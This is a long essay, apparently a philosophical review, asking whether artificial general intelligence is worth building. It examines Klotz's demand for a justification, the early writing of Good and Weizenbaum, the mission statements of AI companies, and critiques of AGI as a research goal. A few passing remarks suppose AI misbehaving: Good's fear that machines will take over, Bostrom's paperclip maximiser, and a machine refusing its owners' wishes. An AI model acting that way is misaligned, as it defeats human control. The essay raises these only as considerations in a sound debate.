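# Is general intelligence worth building? The case for AGI and the justification its researchers owe

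## What it means to take the value of general intelligence as given

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Major research organisations have made building one central to their missions, and researchers often describe it as the ultimate objective of their field. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, a preprint from August 2026, David Klotz of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart argues that AGI research should stop treating the value of general intelligence as axiomatic, meaning as a premise that needs no argument. He writes that research programmes and funding agencies should say explicitly why general intelligence is valuable and take seriously the possibility that it isn't.

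He does not claim that intelligence is worthless or that AI research should end. His reasons for doubt are mostly biological: lineages with nothing like general intelligence have lasted hundreds of millions of years, while humans have lasted about 300,000. He offers the demand as a contribution to a debate and leaves others to turn it into policy.

Klotz gives little direct evidence that the field takes the value of general intelligence for granted. He cites an article that frames AGI as the discipline's ultimate objective, a book by the philosopher Margaret Boden for the phrase "holy grail", and the mission statements in general terms. Calling something a holy grail implies that people want it badly, but not whether they have reasons to. There are reasons, and Klotz spends several pages setting them out as forcefully as he can. A narrower criticism still holds, which is that people give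 reasons for thinking intelligence is good to have, then act as though they had given reasons to build a machine themselves, now.

### "General" and "valuable"

Generality has two meanings, and writers switch between them. It can mean breadth, the range of tasks a system can handle, or transfer, the ability to apply skills to unfamiliar tasks. Of the definitions Klotz reviews, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's (the capacity to achieve goals across diverse environments) is closer to breadth, and François Chollet's (how efficiently a system acquires new skills) is closer to transfer. Psychologists have their own tradition based on the g factor, a statistical measure of how much people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

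What researchers have to justify depends on whether they value AGI for its breadth or for transfer. If AGI is valuable for its breadth, a large enough collection of narrow systems, each built for one task or family of tasks, could in principle deliver the same value. If it is valuable for transfer, no such collection will do, because the value lies in solving problems nobody has listed yet. Klotz calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", a capacity for acquiring other capacities, and he thinks this is why its proponents find AGI so tempting.

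Klotz treats "intelligence" as what philosophers call a thick evaluation, a word that both describes and judges, as "courageous" does. For him, calling a system intelligent means judging how it copes with a particular situation, and he rejects the idea that intelligence is a property the system has regardless of its situation. On that view, the claim that general intelligence is valuable is incomplete unless it specifies where and for whom.

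Another objection is that the goal is too vague to justify. It appears in *On Artificial General Intelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay written in response to a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic body. Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. In the discussion below the essay, its writer pointed out that nobody has a list of those domains, and that for some of them, especially ethics, nobody can say what success would look like. A commenter replied that developers could train a system on many broad tasks that they *can* score, such as raising a company's profits in a simulation, and gradually get something more general. This partly answers the worry about training, but it does less to answer the worry about justification, because a funder who can't say what would count as AGI will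 struggle to say what the money is for.

"Valuable" needs the same care. Klotz separates three kinds of value:

- **Survival value** is what a trait adds to how long a species lasts. A species that could spot an asteroid and deflect it would owe its continued existence to intelligence.
- **Instrumental value** is worth as a means to something else. People used reasoning to wipe out smallpox.
- **Intrinsic value** is worth for its own sake. Many people think it good to understand why the prime numbers never run out, even if nothing useful follows from knowing it.

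Something can have one of these kinds of value without another. A cure for baldness, for example, would have instrumental value but no survival value. The case for intrinsic value is weaker for machines than for people. Klotz lists scientific understanding, art and moral reasoning under this heading, but general intelligence makes these goods possible, so strictly it is a means to them. Whether a machine that proves a theorem understands anything may also depend on whether it is conscious, and the definition of AGI does not require consciousness. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes a 1970 passage in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined machines outliving humanity. Good thought their society might carry on in complex and interesting ways, but that it would be pointless if machines cannot be conscious, because nobody would be there to take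 an interest.

### From "intelligence is valuable" to "we should build it now"

Few people write out the reasoning that leads from the value of intelligence to a particular programme's budget. Reconstructed, it needs something like the following:

1. General intelligence has served humans well.
2. A machine with general intelligence would bring people benefits of a similar kind, and these would exceed its costs and harms.
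3. So a machine with general intelligence would be good to have (from 1 and 2).
4. Building it now is better than building it later, and better than spending the same money and talent on something else.
5. So somebody should build AGI now (from 3 and 4).
6. If somebody should build it now, this programme should, because things will go better with this programme taking part than without it.
7. So this programme should build AGI now (from 5 and 6).

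Taking the value of general intelligence as given means accepting four separate claims: that intelligence has been good for humans, that a machine with it would be good to have, that building one now is better than building it later or doing something else, and that this research programme is the right one. Evidence for any one of these claims is not evidence for the next.

The claim about humans has the best support, and Klotz grants most of it. The human population has passed eight billion, and average lifespans have risen from roughly 30 years before agriculture to over 70 today. He disputes how much we can infer about the long run from success over so short a period. But even a critic who accepts the whole claim could reject the conclusion.

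The benefits of human intelligence are weaker evidence for the value of machine intelligence than they seem. Human intelligence served humans because they were the ones who had it, while many other species fared less well. A machine's intelligence would benefit whoever controls the machine, if anyone does. The analogy with human history gives the argument most of its intuitive appeal, but it leaves out this difference.

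*On Artificial General Intelligence* makes the case for narrow systems. They had already proved themselves in screening tissue samples for cancer and predicting how proteins fold, partly because each task was specific, so developers could tell success from failure and train accordingly. A commenter answered that generality saves developers from collecting fresh data for each task, and gave the example of GPT-3, a language model that learned only to predict the next word but could also translate, correct spelling and play chess. Much stronger general-purpose language models have followed GPT-3, which weakens the essay's contrast between narrow and general systems. The comparison it asks for is still needed, because the usefulness of general systems does not show that making them more general is the best use of the next billion dollars. It also does not settle when to build them, since a machine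 that would be good to have in thirty years, once people have learned to control it, might be very bad to have next year.

A laboratory that established everything down to line 5 would have shown that the world should have AGI, but would still need to argue that the world should get AGI from that laboratory.

### How much value, and who has to show it

Something is valuable if it does any good at all. It is valuable on balance if the good exceeds the harm and the cost. An unqualified good is good in all circumstances, whatever it costs and however people use it. Morphine is valuable, and on a surgical ward it is valuable on balance, but it is not an unqualified good because it can cause addiction.

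Justifying an AGI programme requires showing that AGI would be valuable on balance, compared with the alternatives. It does not require showing that AGI would be an unqualified good, a standard that hardly anything could meet. Klotz rightly objects to framing AGI as an unqualified good, but his objection does not refute the more modest claim. A defender who lists the diseases that AGI might cure has not established that claim either, because the list shows only that AGI would do some good.

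The side with the burden of proof must supply evidence for its claim, and it loses the argument if the evidence falls short. In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden, so a jury that remains unsure should acquit. Who has the burden matters most when the evidence is poor, as evidence about machines that do not yet exist is bound to be.

Klotz makes two requests, the second more demanding than the first. The first is that programmes and funders state why general intelligence is valuable, which a programme could do even if its reasons were bad. The second appeals to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious possible harm before anyone has proved it, and holds that proponents of AGI must demonstrate that its risks are manageable. This is a full burden of proof, because a programme can try to meet it and fail. Klotz does not say what should happen if it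 fails. He denies that his argument amounts to a ban, and concludes only that if nobody can demonstrate the value of general intelligence, the project calls for caution, humility and moral seriousness.

### Why the question comes before alignment

Most discussion of the ethics of AGI concerns alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Klotz points out that this work assumes that AGI should be built. Solving alignment wouldn't settle whether it should be, because a perfectly aligned system might have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, do nothing that narrow systems couldn't do as safely, or faithfully carry out people's terrible wishes. Klotz also argues that a well-aligned AGI would still be dangerous, since the power to change the world tends to exceed the power to predict the effects of those changes.

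The priority is logical, and in practice nobody can answer the two questions in strict order, because whether AGI is valuable on balance depends heavily on how likely alignment is to fail. A commenter made this point against *On Artificial General Intelligence*, which had criticised the Future Fund for asking when AGI would arrive instead of why anyone should pursue it. The commenter thought the fund already shared this concern. It had set the competition because it believed that AGI carried a serious risk of global catastrophe, and one of its questions concerned the chance of extinction, which surely bears on whether to build. That seems correct, but it covers only the harms in line 2 and not the benefits, which Klotz wants programmes to spell out.

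### Good and Weizenbaum

Both the confidence and the doubt are old. Samuel Butler, the first entry in Muehlhauser's timeline, wrote in 1863 that machines would come to rule the world and that people should destroy every one of them. The modern case for building begins with Good, who worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good meant a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which writers now call superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

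Good's sentence makes a claim about value, specifically survival, and the word "early" adds a claim about timing. He did not treat either as self-evident. The paper has a section called "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", though it takes up only about four of some fifty pages. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had roughly weighed the benefits against the harms. He predicted that medicine and other sciences would make giant strides every month, but also that the end of disease would lead to overpopulation and that robots would cause unemployment. He expected the machines to help with the problems they had created. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a very high cost that would nonetheless be "cheap at the price". He also thought that sooner or later there should be a single machine, under the control of the United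 Nations.

Good also answered an objection to AGI in particular. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. In Good's reply, which Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book about AI, Good conceded that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. On Good's account, human-level AGI is not worth its price, and almost all the value lies in the ultraintelligent machines that come after it.

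Later writers have tended to repeat Good's confident claims without his conditions. In his best-known line, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Barrat complains that people who quote the line almost always leave out the proviso, and the quotation site organism.earth ends the sentence at "make". Good himself later became less confident. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

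Joseph Weizenbaum was the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) made fun of the standard essay on that subject, which first lists the good computers have done, often adding that society would have collapsed without them, and then warns of the problems they bring. Good's 1962 chapter fits this description fairly well.

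In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that there should be limits to what computers are tasked to do, as *The Limits of Computation* puts it. He based this on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises. Deciding is computation and can eventually be programmed, while choosing takes judgment, which draws on qualities such as compassion and wisdom that Weizenbaum thought computers would always lack. He concluded that people should never hand important decisions to computers, even if artificial intelligence turns out to be possible.

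That is a limit on use, so somebody could accept it and still build AGI, keeping it to calculation and advice. In a passage that appears in Goodreads' *Computer Power and Human Reason Quotes*, Weizenbaum also wrote that his moral judgments bound only himself, that he did not intend to tell other people what work to take on, and that he urged them only to consider the consequences of what they did. Fifty years later, Klotz instead puts his question to the institutions that run and fund the work, and expects them to answer.

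## What AGI programmes say they are for, and whether that is a justification

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all published statements of purpose, and some of their leaders have written at length about the good that advanced AI could do. Readers can use these texts to check Klotz's complaint that AGI programmes take the value of general intelligence for granted. They can see what benefit each company names, what evidence it gives, and whether it compares AGI with anything else the same money and talent could produce.

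### The benefits that companies name

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which is still on its website, argues that OpenAI should take part in building AGI but gives no argument that AGI should exist. It states OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI, defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. This is a promise about how AGI will turn out if somebody builds it, and it no more justifies building AGI than a fire brigade's mission to limit damage justifies having fires. OpenAI adds that it will try to build AGI itself, because it says it has to be at the cutting edge to deal with AGI's effects on society, and that policy work and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough.

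OpenAI has given reasons elsewhere. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists greater abundance, faster global economic growth, new scientific knowledge and help for everybody with almost any cognitive task, alongside serious risks of misuse, accidents and social disruption. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) predicts that AI will let people do far more than steam engines did, and that most people could live more meaningful lives than most can today. OpenAI (2026) repeated the mission and the principles in its public policy agenda that June. The vocabulary has shifted, however, with "AGI" appearing twelve times in the Charter but only twice in Altman's longer statement, which mostly uses "AI". A reader can't tell from Altman's statement which of the benefits depend on the AI being general.

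Google DeepMind names more concrete benefits. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) expect AGI to help with drug discovery, economic growth and climate change. They also think it could speed up medical diagnosis, give students personalised lessons, and let small organisations tackle problems that only large, rich ones could take on before. Google uses some of the same sentences on its policy page.

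Anthropic is much vaguer, and its company page doesn't mention AGI. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* refers to unprecedented benefits if things go well and unprecedented risks if they go badly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its legal documents name a public good it exists to promote. Willison (2026) compared the wording across versions of those documents. The 2021 version named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions name a goal that is harder to fail at, humanity's "long term benefit".

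Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter from July 2025, sets superintelligence as the goal rather than AGI. Meta wants everyone to have their own superintelligence that helps them achieve their goals, have adventures and be better friends to the people they care about.

Klotz's complaint is false on its simplest reading, because all four companies name a benefit. Nearly all the benefits are instrumental. None of these mission statements includes Good's claim that human survival depends on building the machine.

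### The evidence they give

It would be unfair to expect footnotes in something as short as a mission statement, but Altman presents his predictions as beliefs and cites nothing for them. Dragan and colleagues support their claim of "tangible benefits for billions of people" with examples of what AGI could do.

Google DeepMind has evidence that AI can help people, but it mostly comes from specialised systems. Hassabis and Manyika (2024) describe a database of protein structures, predicted by AlphaFold, that more than two million researchers in 190 countries used within three years for work on malaria vaccines, antimicrobial resistance and enzymes that might break down plastic. Google DeepMind's website also lists weather forecasting, faster sorting algorithms and plasma control in fusion reactors. These achievements came from narrow systems, so they support building more narrow systems at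 least as strongly as they support building AGI.

DeepMind could reply that it got these results because it was aiming at something more general. It set out in 2010 to build general AI systems and practised on games. Successors to its Go-playing program later compressed YouTube videos and found more efficient algorithms. Perhaps such by-products justify pursuing AGI even if it never arrives. That is a respectable argument for the research, but not for building AGI itself. The argument also requires evidence that a laboratory working directly on proteins would have done worse.

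Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the fullest case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what the world might look like if everything goes right. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Like Good, Amodei thinks most of the value would come from machines that exceed human intelligence.

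He works out his argument in most detail for biology. He starts by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and what else holds the task back. Biology is held back by many things, including cells that take days to grow, noisy data, the complexity of living things, and clinical trials that take years. But he thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress, and that most of these are new tools for measuring or altering living things. An example is CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

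Amodei gives several reasons to think that talent limits the rate of such discoveries. The same few people often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier than they were. Successful projects are often small and scrappy, so money can't be the only limit. And many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so more talent could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that powerful AI could make them at ten times the present rate or more, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doesn't guess a hundred times, because some experiments have to follow others and all take time.

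This is a proper argument, and Klotz's complaint doesn't apply to it. It also includes a reason for wanting generality. A narrow system that speeds up one step of research leaves scientists waiting on all the others. Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments and invents new methods as well as analysing data, whereas many biologists think of AI as a way to analyse data, which is no help if the data are bad.

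However, Amodei's premise that discoveries would come ten times faster "if there were a lot more talented, creative researchers" supports training and paying more scientists as much as it supports building powerful AI. He also says that promising work often waits years because other scientists won't support it, but better grant-making might fix some of that. The same people keep making discoveries, perhaps partly because their first success brought them laboratories and money. Amodei may well be right that AI could supply far more talent than any fellowship scheme, but he doesn't compare the two.

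He calls his predictions guesses, says he used no rigorous method to compile his list of expected medical advances, and assumes for the sake of the essay that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon. He deliberately leaves out most of the harms because he sets out to describe a world where everything goes right. The essay is therefore good evidence that the benefits could be very large, but not that they would exceed the harms.

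### What they compare AGI with

Altman compares a future in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence with one in which people hold that power in a decentralised way. Meta contrasts its plan with that of unnamed rivals who would use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on handouts. In both comparisons, superintelligence exists either way, and the futures differ only in who gets to use it. Neither Altman nor Meta compares building it with not building it, or with spending the money on narrow systems.

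In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. These are useful conditions on how and when to build AGI, but OpenAI still assumes that it should build it. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all the language about safety from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company.

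Anthropic tells its staff to do the simple thing that works, and says that it doesn't invent a spaceship when all it needs is a bicycle. The company means this as advice about everyday methods. Applied to its main project, the same advice would supply the missing comparison between building AGI and simpler ways of reaching the same goals.

The closest thing to an alternative comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which shares OpenAI's mission. It has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to two programmes, one of which uses AI to find diagnostics, treatments and cures. A funder can tell whether a disease has been cured, and the aim itself does not require the AI to be general.

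Klotz is still right that these companies say very little about why AGI is a better way to do good than anything else. But these are only four companies, and a public programme that has to defend its budget to a legislature might explain this better.

### What researchers thought they had to justify

Conference papers are a better guide than company mission statements to what the field itself expects people to justify, because researchers write them for other researchers rather than for the public. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and coded more than 3,500 sentences by hand.

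They graded how each paper connected its work to a need in society, from no mention at all to a rigorous justification, and graded its discussion of possible harms similarly. Pairs of readers coded 40% of the papers. Their agreement on the two scales, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.60 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers published all their annotations.

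| How the paper treats a societal need | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention one | 68% |
| Mentions one but doesn't justify the link | 17% |
| Gives some justification for the link | 11% |
| Justifies the link rigorously | 4% |

Of the 100 papers, 98 didn't mention any harms, one mentioned the possibility of harm and one discussed it. The 98 included papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

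Birhane and colleagues also recorded which qualities the papers presented as desirable. Performance was the most common, in 96% of papers, followed by generalization, in 89%. A machine learning system generalizes if it performs well on data or tasks beyond those it learned from, so generalization is closely related to the generality that AGI researchers want. The papers rarely explained why the tasks they used to demonstrate generalization were the right ones. This is probably the best available evidence for Klotz's suspicion that researchers treat generality as good without saying what it is good for.

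This evidence is still indirect, because the study covers machine learning as a whole and the researchers didn't record which papers aimed at AGI. They deliberately chose famous papers and say their method sacrifices breadth for depth. A paper about a faster way to fit a statistical model can also be well worth writing without a paragraph on its benefits to society, since other people will work those out. The newest papers in the sample date from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the figures shouldn't be read as a description of the field today.

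*Examining Axiological Assumptions in Machine Learning Publications* (Malhotra, 2025) describes a similar scheme for coding influential conference papers, but its abstract follows that of Birhane and colleagues almost point for point, so it is hard to count as independent confirmation.

### Different definitions need different justifications

A more basic worry about the companies' reasons is that "AGI" might not name a single thing that anyone could have reasons to build. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sorted definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the choices behind them. Like Klotz, they think that calling something intelligent is partly a value judgment, so they argue that every definition of AGI depends on somebody's view of what is worth doing, whether or not its writers admit this.

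Money is the most obvious case. OpenAI counts only economically valuable work, and Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which the machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Somebody who thinks unpaid care matters as much as paid work, or who cares about physical skill, would choose different tests. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending a machine into an ordinary American home to make coffee, whereas "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, leaves out physical tasks.

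Some researchers want machines to think roughly the way people do, and others care only about results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this difference affects funding. One researcher said he knew of no grants offered in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI. Researchers also disagree about whether a definition must be measurable, and whether to compare the machine with one person or with a whole society. A few look for a machine version of the g factor, and so face the old disputes about whether g causes anything. Bostrom even denies that a machine needs general intelligence to match or surpass humans.

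The choice of tests can settle whether AGI already exists. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that those models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so they must have thought these abilities less important, but they didn't explain why.

The choice that matters most for justification may be whether to accept what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is the ability to achieve whatever goals one happens to have. Legg and Hutter define intelligence this way. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that turns as much of the world as it can into paperclips, which is highly intelligent by this standard and plainly not worth having. Anyone who defines AGI this way can't say that it's valuable without also saying whose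 goals it will serve. The alternative is to count the ability to judge goals as part of intelligence. A machine with that ability might refuse to make the paperclips, but it might also refuse to do what its owners want, which would make it harder for a company to sell.

These disagreements weaken the companies' case for AGI. Amodei's hopes for medicine are a reason to build a system that is superb at biology, but not one that can make coffee or get rich, though each of those would count as AGI by someone's definition.

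### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the ICML conference, turns this worry into a recommendation. Sixteen people wrote it, including all three who wrote *Unsocial Intelligence*. The paper argues that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. It describes six traps, none of which began with AGI, and argues that AGI makes each of them worse.

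1. Illusion of consensus: people share a word and assume they share a goal. News reports and corporate marketing refer to AGI as though everyone knew what it was. By contrast, people who work on privacy or fairness openly treat those ideas as contested.
2. Supercharging bad science: nobody can refute a claim that is vague enough. One group of researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", without checking whether this resembled imagination in people.
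3. Presuming value-neutrality: researchers present a goal as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical choices. The example is Legg and Hutter's "universal intelligence".
4. Goal lottery: a goal wins because of luck or incentives and not on its merits. Researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and reputation, even where the benchmark is a poor guide to how a system performs in use. The paper puts OpenAI's focus on economically valuable work in the same category.
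5. Generality debt: researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality", from the variety of tasks a system can do to whether its performance surprises people, and most papers that rely on the idea don't define it.
6. Normalized exclusion: the people who set the goals leave out most of those affected, along with experts from other fields. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Few of the people whose lives AGI might change would have picked that definition.

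Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals very specifically. The field should pursue many goals by many routes, and might spread its computing power more evenly among them. More people should help set the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines, people the results will affect, and the workers who label data.

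If the field insists on having one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is very close to OpenAI's mission with the AGI taken out. It's also an odd suggestion after asking for specificity, because it's at least as vague as the goal it replaces. They answer that there are established ways of testing whether a technology meets people's needs. That's true of a hospital's patients or a product's users, whose needs somebody can find out, but much less true of human beings in general.

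### Would a better definition help?

The obvious reply to the charge that "AGI" is vague is to define it better. The main attempt is the "levels of AGI" framework, which Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 and which Google still refers readers to. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They wanted a common language for comparing systems, assessing risks and measuring progress, and they based the levels on what a system can do rather than how it does it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat this as the best version of the opposing view. They accept that Morris and colleagues avoid the illusion of consensus by bringing the disagreements into the open, and that a shared standard could specify the particular risks it is meant to control. They also concede that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps altogether.

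More recent definitions haven't all been improvements. Dragan and colleagues still rely on "most cognitive tasks", without saying which tasks or which humans the machine has to match. François Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when we can no longer create benchmarks that are easy for people and impossible for AI. This is clearer, and nobody has to list the tasks in advance. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that the benchmarks themselves become one more score to chase.

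In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise the levels framework more sharply, finding value judgments throughout its seemingly neutral vocabulary for comparing systems. Morris and colleagues gave no reason for excluding physical tasks, which are no harder to measure than mental ones. They insisted on measurable criteria, yet also wanted tests of things that people value beyond money, which are harder to measure. The best vocabulary for tracking progress may not be the best for assessing risk, because somebody first has to decide which risks matter most.

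The 2025 paper makes three points in its rebuttal. First, people usually like AGI as a goal because it promises one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. This is a reason not to make AGI the goal of AI research as a whole, but it doesn't apply to a single laboratory that pursues a well-defined version of AGI while others do other things. Second, no definition will remove the term's cultural baggage. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound beneficial for almost any purpose, so people will keep imagining that AGI will bring utopia or catastrophe, and using those visions to ask for money and power. That prediction seems right, and it gives a laboratory a reason to describe its goal without the term. Third, a quest for AGI draws attention away from what people need. This is a fair warning, but whether it applies to a laboratory depends on how that laboratory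 behaves.

Suppose that a laboratory defined AGI precisely, by publishing a list of a thousand tasks and promising to claim AGI only when its system matched skilled adults on every one. Most of the illusion of consensus would disappear, because anybody could read the list and object to it. The illusion would return if other laboratories used the same name for different lists. That is plausible, since OpenAI alone has defined AGI by economically valuable work, by being generally smarter than humans and, if press reports are right, by profits. The science would also improve, because outsiders could disprove a false claim to have reached AGI. Some bad habits would remain, such as presenting a lucky finding as the original hypothesis, but they are also common in research on narrow systems.

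The laboratory would also have had to say which kind of generality it meant, but it would still owe a reason for wanting that kind.

Listing a thousand tasks leaves the other traps almost unchanged. Somebody has to choose the tasks, and a long technical list can obscure the value judgments in those choices. Incentives can lead people to adopt a precise goal as easily as a vague one. A target of $100 billion in profits, for example, is precise. People whom the laboratory never consulted still have no say in what goes on the list.

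Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that better definitions aren't enough, because a better definition would tell everybody what the goal is without showing that it's a good goal or that the right people chose it. But hidden values, bad incentives and exclusion can also distort cancer research, and nobody concludes that cancer isn't worth curing. The traps that better definitions leave in place support a demand for reasons to pursue AGI, and good enough reasons could meet it.

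A research programme can sometimes be justified even if its overall goal is vague. "Health" is about as contested as "intelligence", but a funder can pay for a malaria vaccine without first defining health. An AGI programme could defend itself similarly by naming particular things it hopes to achieve, but it would then have to explain why it needs AGI to achieve them.

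## The argument that general intelligence solves every other problem

The usual explanation is that general intelligence gives people all their other capacities. People worked out how to make vaccines and fly planes without having evolved to do either, and a machine with the same intelligence could work out whatever we need next. Klotz gives the example of how humans left the African savannah and settled deserts, tundra, tropical forests and ocean islands by inventing clothing, shelter, farming and navigation, rather than by evolving traits such as thicker fur. He adds that cognitive ability is among the strongest predictors of a person's education, income and occupation, and that richer societies tend to invest more in education and research.

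In full, the argument goes something like this:

1. General intelligence lets whoever has it acquire other capacities, including ones nobody foresaw.
2. So a machine with enough of it could acquire the capacities to cure diseases (and perhaps extend lives), supply clean energy and end poverty.
3. Those problems persist mainly because nobody has these capacities yet.
4. So the machine would go most of the way towards solving them.
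5. One general machine would cost less than a separate narrow system for every problem.
6. So building the general machine is the best way to solve them.

Intelligence clearly lets people acquire new capacities, but it is much less clear that poverty persists because nobody is clever enough to end it, or that the general machine would be cheaper. The income figures are also weaker support than they look, because a clever person may earn more partly by getting a job that somebody else would have got, and that advantage disappears if everyone becomes cleverer at once.

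### What would be missing without generality

To test whether the argument supports generality, suppose that narrow systems supplied every capacity on the wish list, with one designing drugs, another controlling fusion reactors and another planning harvests. Would we lose anything of value by not having AGI? If not, "AGI" was only a short name for the list, and a programme could aim at the items directly. Hardly anyone thinks generality in a machine is good for its own sake, so anything missing would have to be a benefit that narrow systems can't deliver.

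AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and scientists who want to know the shape lose nothing if the system can't do anything else. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) attribute AlphaFold's accuracy to training and design choices specific to that task. But people had to decide that protein shapes were worth predicting, and they still decide what to do with the predictions, while an autonomous general AI scientist would make both decisions itself.

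Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an attempt in that direction. The company points out that several of modern biology's main tools began when a scientist noticed something odd in nature. For CRISPR, it was a repeat in bacterial DNA. Anthropic's biologists asked Claude, a general-purpose model, to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking reverse transcriptase.

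A protein predictor could not have done this. A narrow program for finding repeats could have, but only if somebody had thought to look for them there. So a general scientist, unlike a set of narrow systems, can notice things that nobody told it to look for.

However, narrow systems are used by people, who already have general intelligence. They can choose the question, carry an idea from one field to another, and stop when something looks odd. The fair comparison is therefore between AGI and people who have good narrow tools. AGI would add generality that is faster, cheaper or more plentiful than the human kind. Defenders of AGI can give three reasons to want that.

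One argument for generality is that knowledge from one field often helps in another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training a system on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. When they don't, the tasks can compete for the model's capacity and make it worse at each, which researchers call negative transfer. Some large models address this by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, so a system that looks general may be a collection of specialists. This supports specialisation as an engineering method, but it won't reassure people who want to avoid AGI, because the collection as a whole could still be one.

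A general system may also be cheaper because its cost is shared across tasks. Suppose it costs *G* to build and *a* to adapt to each new task, while each narrow system costs *n*. For *N* tasks, the general system is cheaper if *G* + *Na* < *Nn*, which means *N* > *G*/(*n* − *a*). If the general system cost $10 billion, adapting it cost $1 million a task and each narrow system cost $101 million, they would break even at a hundred tasks. I invented these figures, and a programme that relies on this argument should supply real ones.

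The formula also counts tasks without regard to their importance. If a dozen diseases account for most of the benefit, a dozen narrow systems might capture most of it.

The last reason, and I think the best, is that nobody can build a narrow system for a problem nobody has foreseen. How much this matters depends on how quickly people could build one after the problem appeared. A few months' delay might lead to a great many deaths in a pandemic but do almost no harm if a crop disease is spreading slowly.

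### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think mathematics rules out a machine that is good at everything. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorems from the 1990s. In one version, every learning algorithm has the same accuracy on examples it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible problems. For yes-or-no questions, that accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

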